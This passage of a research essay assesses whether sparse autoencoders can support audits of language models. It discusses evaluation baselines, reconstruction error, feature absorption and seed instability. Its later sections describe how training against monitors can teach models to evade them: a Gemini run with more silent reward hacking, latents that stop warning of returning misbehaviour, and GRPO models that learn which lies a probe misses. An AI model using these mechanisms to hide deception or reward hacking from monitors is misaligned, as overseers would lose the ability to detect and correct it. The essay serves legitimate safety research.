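The headline result uses the best baseline for each metric, so the 0.69 on probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 on RAVEL from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every metric. Korznikov and colleagues also ran 30 comparisons between trained SAEs and baselines, across three layers in two models. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on RAVEL in 20. Each dictionary had only three seeds, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equal. For most of these results, it is more accurate to say that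 the baselines came close to the trained SAE than that they matched it.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and u any direction at right angles to it. The rule allows the latent to end up at:

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so nearly every feature is almost at right angles to r. Training can therefore give the latent a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random directions. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that no latent has a realistic chance of pointing straight at a given feature, but their rule still allows it to point roughly towards one. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still permits a similarity of about 0.31, the probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and the RAVEL score from 0.728 to 0.681. These results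 show that latents can score well even when their directions are badly aimed, but not that those directions contain nothing learned.

The frozen decoder is a cleaner test, and here the RAVEL score did fall, from 0.720 to 0.554. The scores at the other two layers are hard to interpret. The trained SAEs reached only 0.51 to 0.53 there and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52, probably because neither group's edits were working. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely on the intended fact and leave all the others alone. One baseline on Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of 0.000 and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL, against 0.527 for the trained SAE.

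Chanin went further and made the whole dictionary random. He replaced the weights of one of Google's public SAEs with random ones and set the threshold so that about as many latents were active per token as before (124.5 against 124.7). He scored this dictionary, the original, and a copy with its decoder directions shuffled:

| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
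| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

All six metrics scored the random dictionary lower than the original, so none of them is completely uninformative. TPP's margin is small, given that the original dictionary's score of 0.046 has a standard deviation of 0.029 across three runs. RAVEL and SCR showed the clearest differences, and they also detected the shuffled decoder, which probing and automated interpretability did not.

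The probing scores show why an auditor needs to see the null result next to the real one. The random dictionary gets an accuracy of 0.744, about two thirds of the way from guessing (0.5) to the real score (0.858), so the real score is less impressive than it looks against guessing alone. With thousands of latents to choose from, a few will separate French text from English by luck. Korznikov and colleagues explain their own probing results the same way.

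Chanin's fully random SAE scored 0.694 on automated interpretability, slightly below the 0.71 that a judge would get on SAEBench's standard test by answering "inactive" every time. It had no training and found nothing a label could capture. Heap and colleagues got high scores from random networks because they trained their SAEs, which found the token structure that survives in a random network. The interpretability score therefore seems to depend on whether the SAE was trained, and much less on whether the underlying model has learned anything.

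### Data with known features

Null models show which explanations a score can't rule out. Artificial data allows a more direct check, because researchers choose the features and can count how many an SAE finds.

Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data's true number of features and sparsity. In the simpler version of the data, every feature was equally common. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

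In the more realistic version, some features were active in about 6% of the samples and others in only one in 300,000. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, and the rare ones had no matching latents. Because explained variance is an average, we would expect missing rare features to lower it very little, and in this setting researchers could count the features that were missing.

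The TopK result is the paper's most favorable finding for SAEs. It shows that recovery was possible in the simple setting, so the other three designs failed because of how they trained, not because the data was unsolvable. TopK's advantage may not carry over to real models, though. On Gemma's activations, handicapped versions of TopK scored close to the fully trained one, as they had for the other designs. The artificial data is also more crowded, with 20 active features sharing 100 dimensions, while the main SAEs on Gemma used 160 latents in 2,304 dimensions. Its features also occur independently, unlike those in real text. But Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on a public benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best.

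Chanin used that benchmark, SynthSAEBench, to test the metrics themselves. The benchmark has 16,384 known features, partly arranged in hierarchies such as "pig" under "animal". He trained 35 SAEs of five designs on it, measured how closely each one's directions matched the true features, and checked whether the standard metrics ranked the SAEs in the same order. For features within the SAEs' capacity, the rank correlation for sparse probing was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. TPP's was about zero at its usual setting. SCR's was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores at 500. Even with ten latents, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

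Both scores also declined during training on a real model. TPP with 50 or more latents declined for all four SAEs that Chanin followed, and SCR at its usual setting declined for two of them.

Sparse probing did best in this check, but an audit could still find an almost perfect probing score when many latents point well away from the features they supposedly represent. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79.

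The test could not include automated interpretability, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model. An auditor relies on feature labels more than on anything else in the suite, but the score for those labels has not been compared with known features.

Chanin judges sae-probes, the larger version of sparse probing, to be the most reliable metric in the suite. Repeating the test on the same SAE with a different random seed changed its scores by about 0.2%, compared with 3–6% for SCR and up to 39% for TPP. Apart from reconstruction and related measures, it was also the best metric for distinguishing four quite different SAEs. Reliability here means that the test ranks dictionaries consistently. The same test gave a random dictionary 0.745 and couldn't detect a shuffled decoder, so it is more useful to a researcher choosing between SAE designs than to an auditor deciding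 whether to trust one.

### What the scores can still support

These results undermine the first step in the argument for a clean audit, which infers from good scores that the auditor can trust the dictionary. That inference works only if a dictionary that captured the computation is much more likely to score well than one that didn't. But dictionaries for networks with no learned computation have scored high on interpretability, and dictionaries that missed over 90% of the known features have had high explained variance. A high score is therefore compatible with a good dictionary but isn't proof of one.

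A very low score is more informative than a high one. If an SAE's explained variance is near zero, or its probing accuracy is no better than a random dictionary's, an auditor has good reason to stop there.

The critics do not conclude that SAEs are useless. Heap and colleagues say that trained models may well yield latents that random ones don't, and Korznikov and colleagues direct their criticism at the evaluation methods. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explained their doubts about SAEs in an update that also said SAEs show far more structure than chance would produce. They also criticised averaging interpretability over randomly chosen latents, because it barely penalises an SAE for having a few uninterpretable latents that are active all the time. They tried weighting each latent by how often it is active. That is sensible for judging how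 much of the model's ordinary activity has a good label, but it would make the score even less sensitive to a latent for rare misconduct.

Trained latents can beat random directions even when an overall score hides it. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used SAE latents to check language models' predictions about clinical trials. For each of many trial attributes, it picked the single best latent on half of the trials and tested it on the other half. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most cases with few false alarms. The latents averaged 0.399, random directions 0.221, and individual neurons 0.137. Yet when a probe could combine many latents to predict whether a trial would be completed, the SAE's advantage over a random dictionary was only 1.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to +4.9. A probe can combine random directions into a useful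 predictor, but an auditor who watches one latent as an alarm can't, so the F1 comparison is closer to the auditor's situation. That comparison favours the SAE, though an F1 of 0.399 would still be poor for an alarm.

Another way to separate real latents from accidental ones is to retrain the SAE with a different random seed and see which latents recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 could earn high interpretability scores, but their latents did not recur across seeds. This is a little surprising if most of the latents detected single tokens, since a detector for a common word should recur. Still, the result suggests that recurrence measures something the labels don't capture.

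Recurrence also takes much longer to develop than good reconstruction. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared SAEs from different seeds by matching each latent in one to the most similar latent in the other. On a small transformer trained to do modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when the SAEs agreed no better than random dictionaries would. Agreement then kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 2.44 times the random level. On Pythia-410M, it reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level with enough training. Korznikov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one SAE. After 5% of training, its explained variance was 0.80, close to its final 0.86, but most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points. An auditor who stops training when the reconstruction looks good could therefore get a dictionary that depends heavily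 on the seed.

A latent that recurs across seeds deserves more trust, but one that doesn't may still be real. A rare behaviour gives the SAE few examples to learn from, so the latent for that behaviour could easily appear under one seed and not another.

Auditors can also test a single latent directly, whatever the dictionary's average score. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic suppressed ten random latents as a null model for the test-awareness directions. Only suppressing the test-awareness directions affected misconduct. This is evidence that those directions mattered to the model's behaviour, and it would hold even if most of the dictionary were junk.

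This helps far more when an audit finds something than when it finds nothing. If an alarm latent activates, the auditor can read the transcript, steer the model and compare the effect with that of random latents. If no latent activates, the auditor has nothing to steer or read and must rely on the dictionary as a whole. The average scores are poor support for relying on it.

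## What the dictionary leaves out

When no alarm latent activates, the auditor has to assume that an unwanted computation would have shown up among the latents. The computation could instead be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce, in a latent with a misleading label, in a layer without an SAE, or in a version of the model other than the one the SAE was trained on. Researchers have found evidence for each of these possibilities, mostly by studying harmless behaviour in small open models.

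### Reconstruction error

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and an error term:

x = x̂ + ε

The error term is part of the model's activation, and later layers use it. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M, where the errors made up 1–15% of the variance, and studied how the model chooses between singular and plural verbs. Some of these SAEs were on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Removing those SAEs' errors severely disrupted the model's performance, and *RelP* (2025) reports the same result. Both studies removed errors at many layers at once, so the damage could accumulate, and the error at any one layer may matter less.

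Researchers once hoped that larger dictionaries would make the error disappear. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that part of it probably won't. They divided the error in two (a constant offset is left out here):

ε = Bx + n

B is the matrix that best predicts the SAE's error from the activation x, and n is the rest of the error. In public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, Bx accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. A feature's direction is present in x even if the SAE has no latent for it, so a matrix can recover the direction. Engels and colleagues therefore think that Bx contains most of the features the SAE has yet to learn. The remainder looks different, since a new SAE trained on n left 59% of the variance in n unexplained, while one trained on Bx left 54% of the variance in Bx. The latents of the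 SAE trained on n were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable.

In the middle layers, Bx shrank as dictionaries grew, but n stayed about the same size at a given L0. A slower, more thorough method of choosing the active latents reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed n. Both parts of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so n is not just harmless noise. Larger SAEs also made their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. An auditor who sees a large error on a suspicious passage therefore can't count on a somewhat larger dictionary to remove it.

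More recent work suggests that the size of the error is a poor guide to what information is lost. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and L0 but preserve different information. For example, suppose the activation (1, 0) represents chess and (0, 1) represents concealment. One SAE reconstructs them as (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), and another as (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per activation, but the first loses half of the concealment signal and the second loses none.

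*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B. It tested how well the effects of individual latents predicted the model's behaviour when researchers combined those latents. Across three simple language tasks, the correlation between reconstruction error and prediction error was never above 0.03.

There is also evidence that the error can be mostly irrelevant to prediction. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE that concentrates on the part of the activation relevant to prediction. Its error was mostly at right angles to the direction that affects the next-token prediction, and replacing the activations with its reconstructions improved the model's predictions. Restoring the small part of the error that lay along that direction still lowered the loss by 0.111. These results are encouraging for ordinary text, but a direction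 that hardly affects the average prediction could still affect a rare decision to hide something.

Rare features are especially likely to end up in the error term. This happened to the missing features when Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data, and it seems to happen in real models too. Engels and colleagues cite work on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, which found that how often a concept appeared predicted whether an SAE would learn a feature for it.

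### Absorption

A dictionary can also contain the relevant information under the wrong label, as with the "pig" and "mammal" latents described earlier. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a latent in one of Google's public SAEs that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was not active on "short", although the model could spell the word, but a separate latent for "short" was. The "short" latent was only about a fifth as similar in direction to "starts with S" as the main latent, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of that signal.

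Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model used this signal. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so the latent had absorbed the more general "starts with S" feature.

Absorption lowers the training loss. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. When both are present at strength 1, two separate latents reconstruct them perfectly with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single latent with direction (p + c)/√2 and strength √2 does the same with a penalty of 1.41λ. Because "short" never occurs without "starts with S", the combined latent works whenever "short" occurs. In a simulation with four features, an SAE recovered all four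 perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the sparsity didn't solve the problem. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have first-letter latents that were usually right when active but missed many cases, while those with a high L0 caught more cases but gave more false alarms.

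If an SAE has a specific latent for deleting failed tests, a general "deception" latent might stay off in those cases, and an auditor would miss them unless they also watched the specific latent. Nobody has shown this for deception. Most of the evidence concerns spelling, though *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test for this effect to families of concepts.

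Context can also make latents inactive. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) looked at latents that were active on a noun in a basic prompt but not on the same noun in a constructed phrase. A substantial share of these latents were active on the noun at earlier layers, which the paper takes as a sign that the model was still using them. This evidence is indirect because the test applied an SAE from one layer to the activations of other layers. The test also did not account for all the lost latents.

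### Features that are not single directions

An SAE gives each latent one direction, but some features need more than one. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular features in the language models Mistral and Llama. Days of the week, for example, can lie around a circle in two dimensions, with Sunday next to Monday. An SAE can describe the circle with four latents pointing at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so that any point on the circle is a sum of at most two of them. Four latents at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees would work equally well. Each latent covers an arc of the circle, so its label describes only part of the concept.

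If a model represented something like "how closely is someone watching me?" in this way, several latents might each become moderately active without any reaching an alarm threshold. Engels and colleagues also mention features in small recurrent networks that don't fit any set of directions, because the network distinguishes them by the length of the activation vector. It is unclear how common such features are in large language models.

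### Different seeds, different latents

Circular features are one reason to expect that retraining an SAE will produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how different they are in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one part of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They then paired latents across the two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

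SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer words and had almost nothing in common with it. An auditor who trained only the second SAE wouldn't have known that the first latent existed.

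Older SAEs that use the sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, which is a problem for auditors because they need large dictionaries to find rare features.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports more reassuring results. Across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, although the matching rule was looser and compared only decoder directions. Most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. Those that almost never did were typically active on word fragments and punctuation. Removing them barely affected reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. As a group, the unstable latents covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run. The SAEs often seemed to divide that region along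 different axes, so an SAE that lacks a particular latent may still capture the same information.

The auditor still has a problem, because an alarm depends on individual latents. The small effect of unstable latents is also an average over ordinary text, and Paulo and Belrose found that the least active latents were the least likely to recur. Suppose a latent for concealment appears in 30% of training runs. One SAE would miss it 70% of the time, and five independent SAEs would all miss it about 17% of the time. The auditor can't tell from good scores whether an SAE has learned the latent, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also finds that SAEs can behave similarly without learning the same features.

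### Other layers and other versions of the model

Anthropic's SAE for Mythos Preview covered one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. An SAE there can describe only what is in the residual stream at that point. It can't detect something that an earlier layer computes and a later one overwrites before that point, or a decision that the model makes in the last third of its layers. For such a decision, the SAE might show the facts behind it, such as "the tests failed" and "nobody will check", without showing the decision itself.

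Auditors can train SAEs on more layers, but using them together compounds their errors. *ReSAE* (2026) addresses this by training each SAE only on the part of a layer's activation that a linear prediction from earlier activations misses. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better when the researchers replaced several layers at once. An auditor who chose SAEs by explained variance would therefore have picked the wrong set for an audit of several layers.

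The SAE may also come from an earlier version of the model. Auditors often reuse an old SAE because training a new one is expensive. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many of the behaviours that interest researchers first appear during fine-tuning, so an SAE from before fine-tuning may have no latent for them. They work on crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary for two versions of a model.

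Stable reconstruction is weak evidence that an old SAE still works. *Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, argues that SAEs trained on base models reconstruct the chat versions well because fine-tuning keeps the same features but changes when and how strongly they are active. A latent's label comes from the passages that activated it in the old version, so the label can become wrong while reconstruction stays good. The stability checks in Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 audit would therefore catch a large change in the activations, but not a latent that had taken on a new role.

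Checking sparsity as well as reconstruction is still worthwhile. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied an official SAE for Gemma 3 1B to versions of the model with half the weights removed. With the cruder of two removal methods, unexplained variance rose from 1.1% to 7.7%, a level many researchers would accept. But the number of active latents per token fell by more than half, from 11.4 to 4.5, which an auditor who looked only at reconstruction would have missed.

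### Google DeepMind's test on unfamiliar prompts

An audit is most useful when it works on situations its designers didn't anticipate. In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful and harmless requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets, used different jailbreaks, and included harmless prompts that looked harmful.

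Smith and colleagues found that probes on SAE latents did worse on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe on the full activations. They had expected the SAE probes to do well, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. The linear probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent couldn't even fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it well but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

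They also trained probes on the SAE's full reconstruction, which tests more directly what the SAE leaves out. The table gives the loss in performance compared with a probe on the original activations:

| SAE | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original public SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar test prompts. Anyone who checked only familiar prompts would have concluded that the SAE kept almost everything relevant to harmful intent. On unfamiliar prompts, the probe using the SAE would rank a harmful request below a harmless one about 5% of the time, while the probe on the original activations would do so about 0.1% of the time.

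Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected in a discussion of the results that probes on a few latents don't test whether an SAE is complete. Such probes might not generalise better even with a perfect SAE, because "harmful intent" as the datasets define it might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. This is a good objection to the results with 1 or 20 latents, but it is weaker against the reconstruction results, since a perfect reconstruction would contain everything in the original activation.

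Other comparisons had similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match SAEs even on tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting flaws in a dataset. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. But a linear probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour, and an auditor looking for an unknown aim has none. SAEs are still useful for suggesting what to look for. In the DeepMind project, the researchers used a latent for question marks to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they corrected the data.

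Changing how SAEs are trained can partly remedy both absorption and poor performance on unfamiliar data. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, randomly replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "...". This breaks up words that usually occur together, so the SAE gains less by merging their features. They tested it on Matryoshka SAEs, which already had relatively little absorption.

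On a scale where 100 means no absorption, masking raised the score at an L0 of 20 from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma-2-2B. That removes about a sixth of the measured absorption on Pythia and two fifths on Gemma. On Gemma, however, masking made absorption slightly worse at an L0 of 80 (from 99.0 to 97.3) and 160 (from 99.2 to 99.0). Average performance on eight unfamiliar datasets rose by 1.5% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma at an L0 of 20, but probes on the original activations still did better. Masking takes little compute and seems worth using for very sparse SAEs, but it only reduces these problems.

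### Measuring how much of a behaviour the latents carry

Auditors can test whether a known behaviour depends on the latents or the error term by using the split that Marks and colleagues used. Suppose a model sometimes hides a mistake from its user. The check goes as follows, with invented numbers.

1. Write two prompts of equal length that differ in one word, so that the model tends to hide the mistake after prompt A and admit it after prompt B. Take one concealing reply and one honest reply, and measure how much of their combined probability the model gives to the concealing one. Say this is 40% for A and 4% for B.
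2. Run A again, but replace the activation at the SAE's layer with the reconstruction x̂ at every token. Say the figure falls to 12%.
3. Add the error term ε back. The figure must return to 40%, because x̂ + ε is the original activation. If it doesn't, there is a bug.
4. Run A with its normal activation plus a disturbance as long as ε, pointing along the difference between two unrelated activations. Say the figure is 37%.
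5. Run B with its own reconstruction but with the error term from A. Say the figure is 25%.

The difference to explain is 40 − 4 = 36 points. A's reconstruction alone preserves 12 − 4 = 8 of them, or 22%. The other 78% depends on the error term. In step 5, A's error term can produce 25 − 4 = 21 points, or 58%, without A's reconstruction. The remaining 20% or so appears only when both are present.

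Step 4 checks whether removing the error might lower the figure simply because any disturbance of that size disrupts the model. Engels and colleagues describe earlier studies in which SAE errors seemed unusually damaging compared with random disturbances, until researchers compared them with differences between real activations instead. Here such a disturbance lowers the figure by only 3 points and removing the error lowers it by 28, so the error term contains something specific to the behaviour. In this invented case, the auditor could learn little from inactive latents about whether the model was hiding a mistake.

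Anthropic could run a version of this check on the episode where Mythos Preview deleted a test file and the SAE showed no latent for awareness of a grader. If the deletion depended heavily on the error term, that would support Anthropic's suspicion that the SAE was too small.

A good result on this check can still mislead. Even if the reconstruction preserves 95% of the behaviour, the latents that carry it may have harmless labels. Those latents may also represent only the facts from which later layers compute that hiding the mistake would succeed, so that no latent represents concealment. The result applies to one layer and one pair of prompts, so the auditor should repeat the check on many pairs and look at the worst cases as well as the average. The check also requires an example of the behaviour, so it can't measure what the dictionary leaves out about an aim the model has never revealed.

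## Whether training has removed the warning signs but not the behaviour

A latent can also stay inactive because training has suppressed it. Suppose an SAE has a reliable latent for concealment, and training penalises the model for activating it. A clean result might then mean that the model has stopped concealing things, or only that it now conceals them without activating the latent. This can happen without the model intending it, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

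Suppose training maximises this quantity:

J = R − λs

Suppose training scores a model by R − λs, where R is the task reward, s is the strength of a warning signal, such as a latent or a probe's output, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A model earns R = 1 if it cheats and R = 0 if it tries honestly and fails. Cheating normally produces a signal of s = 1, so with λ = 2 it scores −1, while honesty scores 0. But a version of the model that cheats with s = 0 would score 1, the highest of the three. Training may never produce that version, but will reinforce it if it does.

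### How a monitor's verdict gets into training

The most direct way to train the signal away is to add it to the training loss. If the signal comes from a latent or a probe, the developer can calculate exactly how each weight affects it, and every training step can move the weights in the direction that lowers the signal fastest.

A developer can also train normally, run the monitor on several versions of the model, and keep the version with the fewest alarms. This is less likely to hide deception than training the model to avoid alarms, because the developer can choose only among versions that training produced for other reasons. But it still favours versions whose deceptive behaviour the monitor happens to miss.

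A probe's output can also influence training by accident. For example, a developer might show a probe's alarm to the people who rate the model's replies, intending only to help them. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, point out that this amounts to training with the probe, because the alarm influences the ratings the model learns from. An auditor who asks only whether the probe was part of the loss function would miss this.

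### Written reasoning in a Gemini training run

The clearest recent accident involved a model's written reasoning, not its activations. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning text. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, so anyone monitoring them would have thought the problem was shrinking. But signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

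If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Hacking-related words would then have declined much faster than openly discussed hacks, so the model probably also used fewer or milder words for the hacks it still mentioned.

In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, though it compares only two runs. The reasoning also remained useful, since the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.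 Baker and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2025 when they deliberately penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to hack a task. According to Cundy and Gleave, the reasoning changed to avoid triggering the monitor.

Activations might be harder to clean up in this way, because a model can often do a task without writing a particular word but not without computing something. But the computation can still move away from the latents a developer penalised.

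### Blocking latents during fine-tuning

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised SAE latents directly to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly on unrelated prompts too. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on wrong financial advice and looked for latents at layer 20 whose activation had risen or fallen. They kept the 20 latents for which steering one way made the original model misbehave and steering the other way made the fine-tuned model behave better.

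Next, they repeated the fine-tuning from the original model with an extra penalty. For latents that rise with misbehaviour, the penalty is:

L_block = mean over tokens of Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ,original)²

Here zₖ is the activation of latent k in the model during training, and zₖ,original is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty is zero unless fine-tuning raises the latent's activation above its original level. A matching term applies to latents whose activation falls when the model misbehaves.

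The method worked well at first. Without the penalty, the model misbehaved on 40% of unrelated test prompts, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of replies were then incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 gave about the same safety benefit with little extra incoherence. The same 20 latents also worked when Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned on other kinds of bad advice and on insecure code. Across six domains, misbehaviour fell by 93% on average, incoherent replies rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the intended task fell by about 4%. Penalising random latents did not produce the same benefit.

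These figures come from judges who read the model's replies, so the penalty reduced the behaviour and not only the signal. But the figures apply to one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model for more passes, misbehaviour gradually returned, even under strong penalties.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for the return of misbehaviour. Later layers might have learned to produce it without help from layer 20, but it also returned when those layers were frozen. The latents might have changed their meaning, which they consider less likely, partly because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. That is weak evidence, because reconstruction can easily stay good when a latent's meaning changes. They favour the third explanation, that the model came to use other directions at or before layer 20. When they replaced the layer-20 activations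 with those of the original model during each reply, the misbehaviour disappeared. A new search found other latents at layer 20 that could steer the misbehaviour, and penalising the old and new latents together kept it lower.

The replacement test shows that the cause lay at or before layer 20, but it doesn't show whether the model used new directions or old latents took on new meanings. In either case, the 20 latents, which were good warning signs before training, would probably have been poor ones for an auditor afterwards, because the penalty held them near their original levels while the behaviour came back.

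The researchers could also see the problem return because the fine-tuned models misbehaved openly, an advantage that an audit for deception wouldn't have. A deceptive model would behave well on the same test prompts, and the silent latents would then seem to confirm that the problem was gone. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training on data that rewarded bad advice, which constantly pushed the models back towards the behaviour. A developer who also removed the bad data might get a more lasting benefit.

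### When training with a lie detector produced honest models

Cundy and Gleave tested whether training with a deception probe makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the probe. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same question. They trained a linear probe on 5% of the data, using activations from a model's middle layer, and used it to label the rest. A truthful reply scored 1, a deceptive reply that the probe caught scored −1, and a deceptive reply that it missed scored 2. These scores determined how likely simulated raters were to prefer each reply. Undetected lies therefore scored highest, as they might if raters liked a pleasing falsehood and couldn't recognise it.

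The results depended heavily on how the model learned. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model writes several replies to each question and learns from their scores, so it can discover which lies succeed. With DPO, it learns only from pairs of replies that already exist. Three of the trained models gave these results on 100 prompts:

| Training method | Lies the probe caught in the original data | Deceptive replies after training |
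|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The change under GRPO was abrupt. Once the probe caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's replies were deceptive. A simple calculation shows why this is worrying. If the probe catches a share t of lies and the model can't tell which ones, lying earns on average:

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Lying scores higher on average than the 1 point for honesty only if the probe catches less than a third of lies. Models that lied indiscriminately would therefore have scored worse than honest ones against a probe that caught 70%. The GRPO models lied anyway because they had learned to tell the kinds of lies the probe missed.

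Staying close to an honest model also helped. GRPO subtracts a penalty from the reward:

J = R − β·KL

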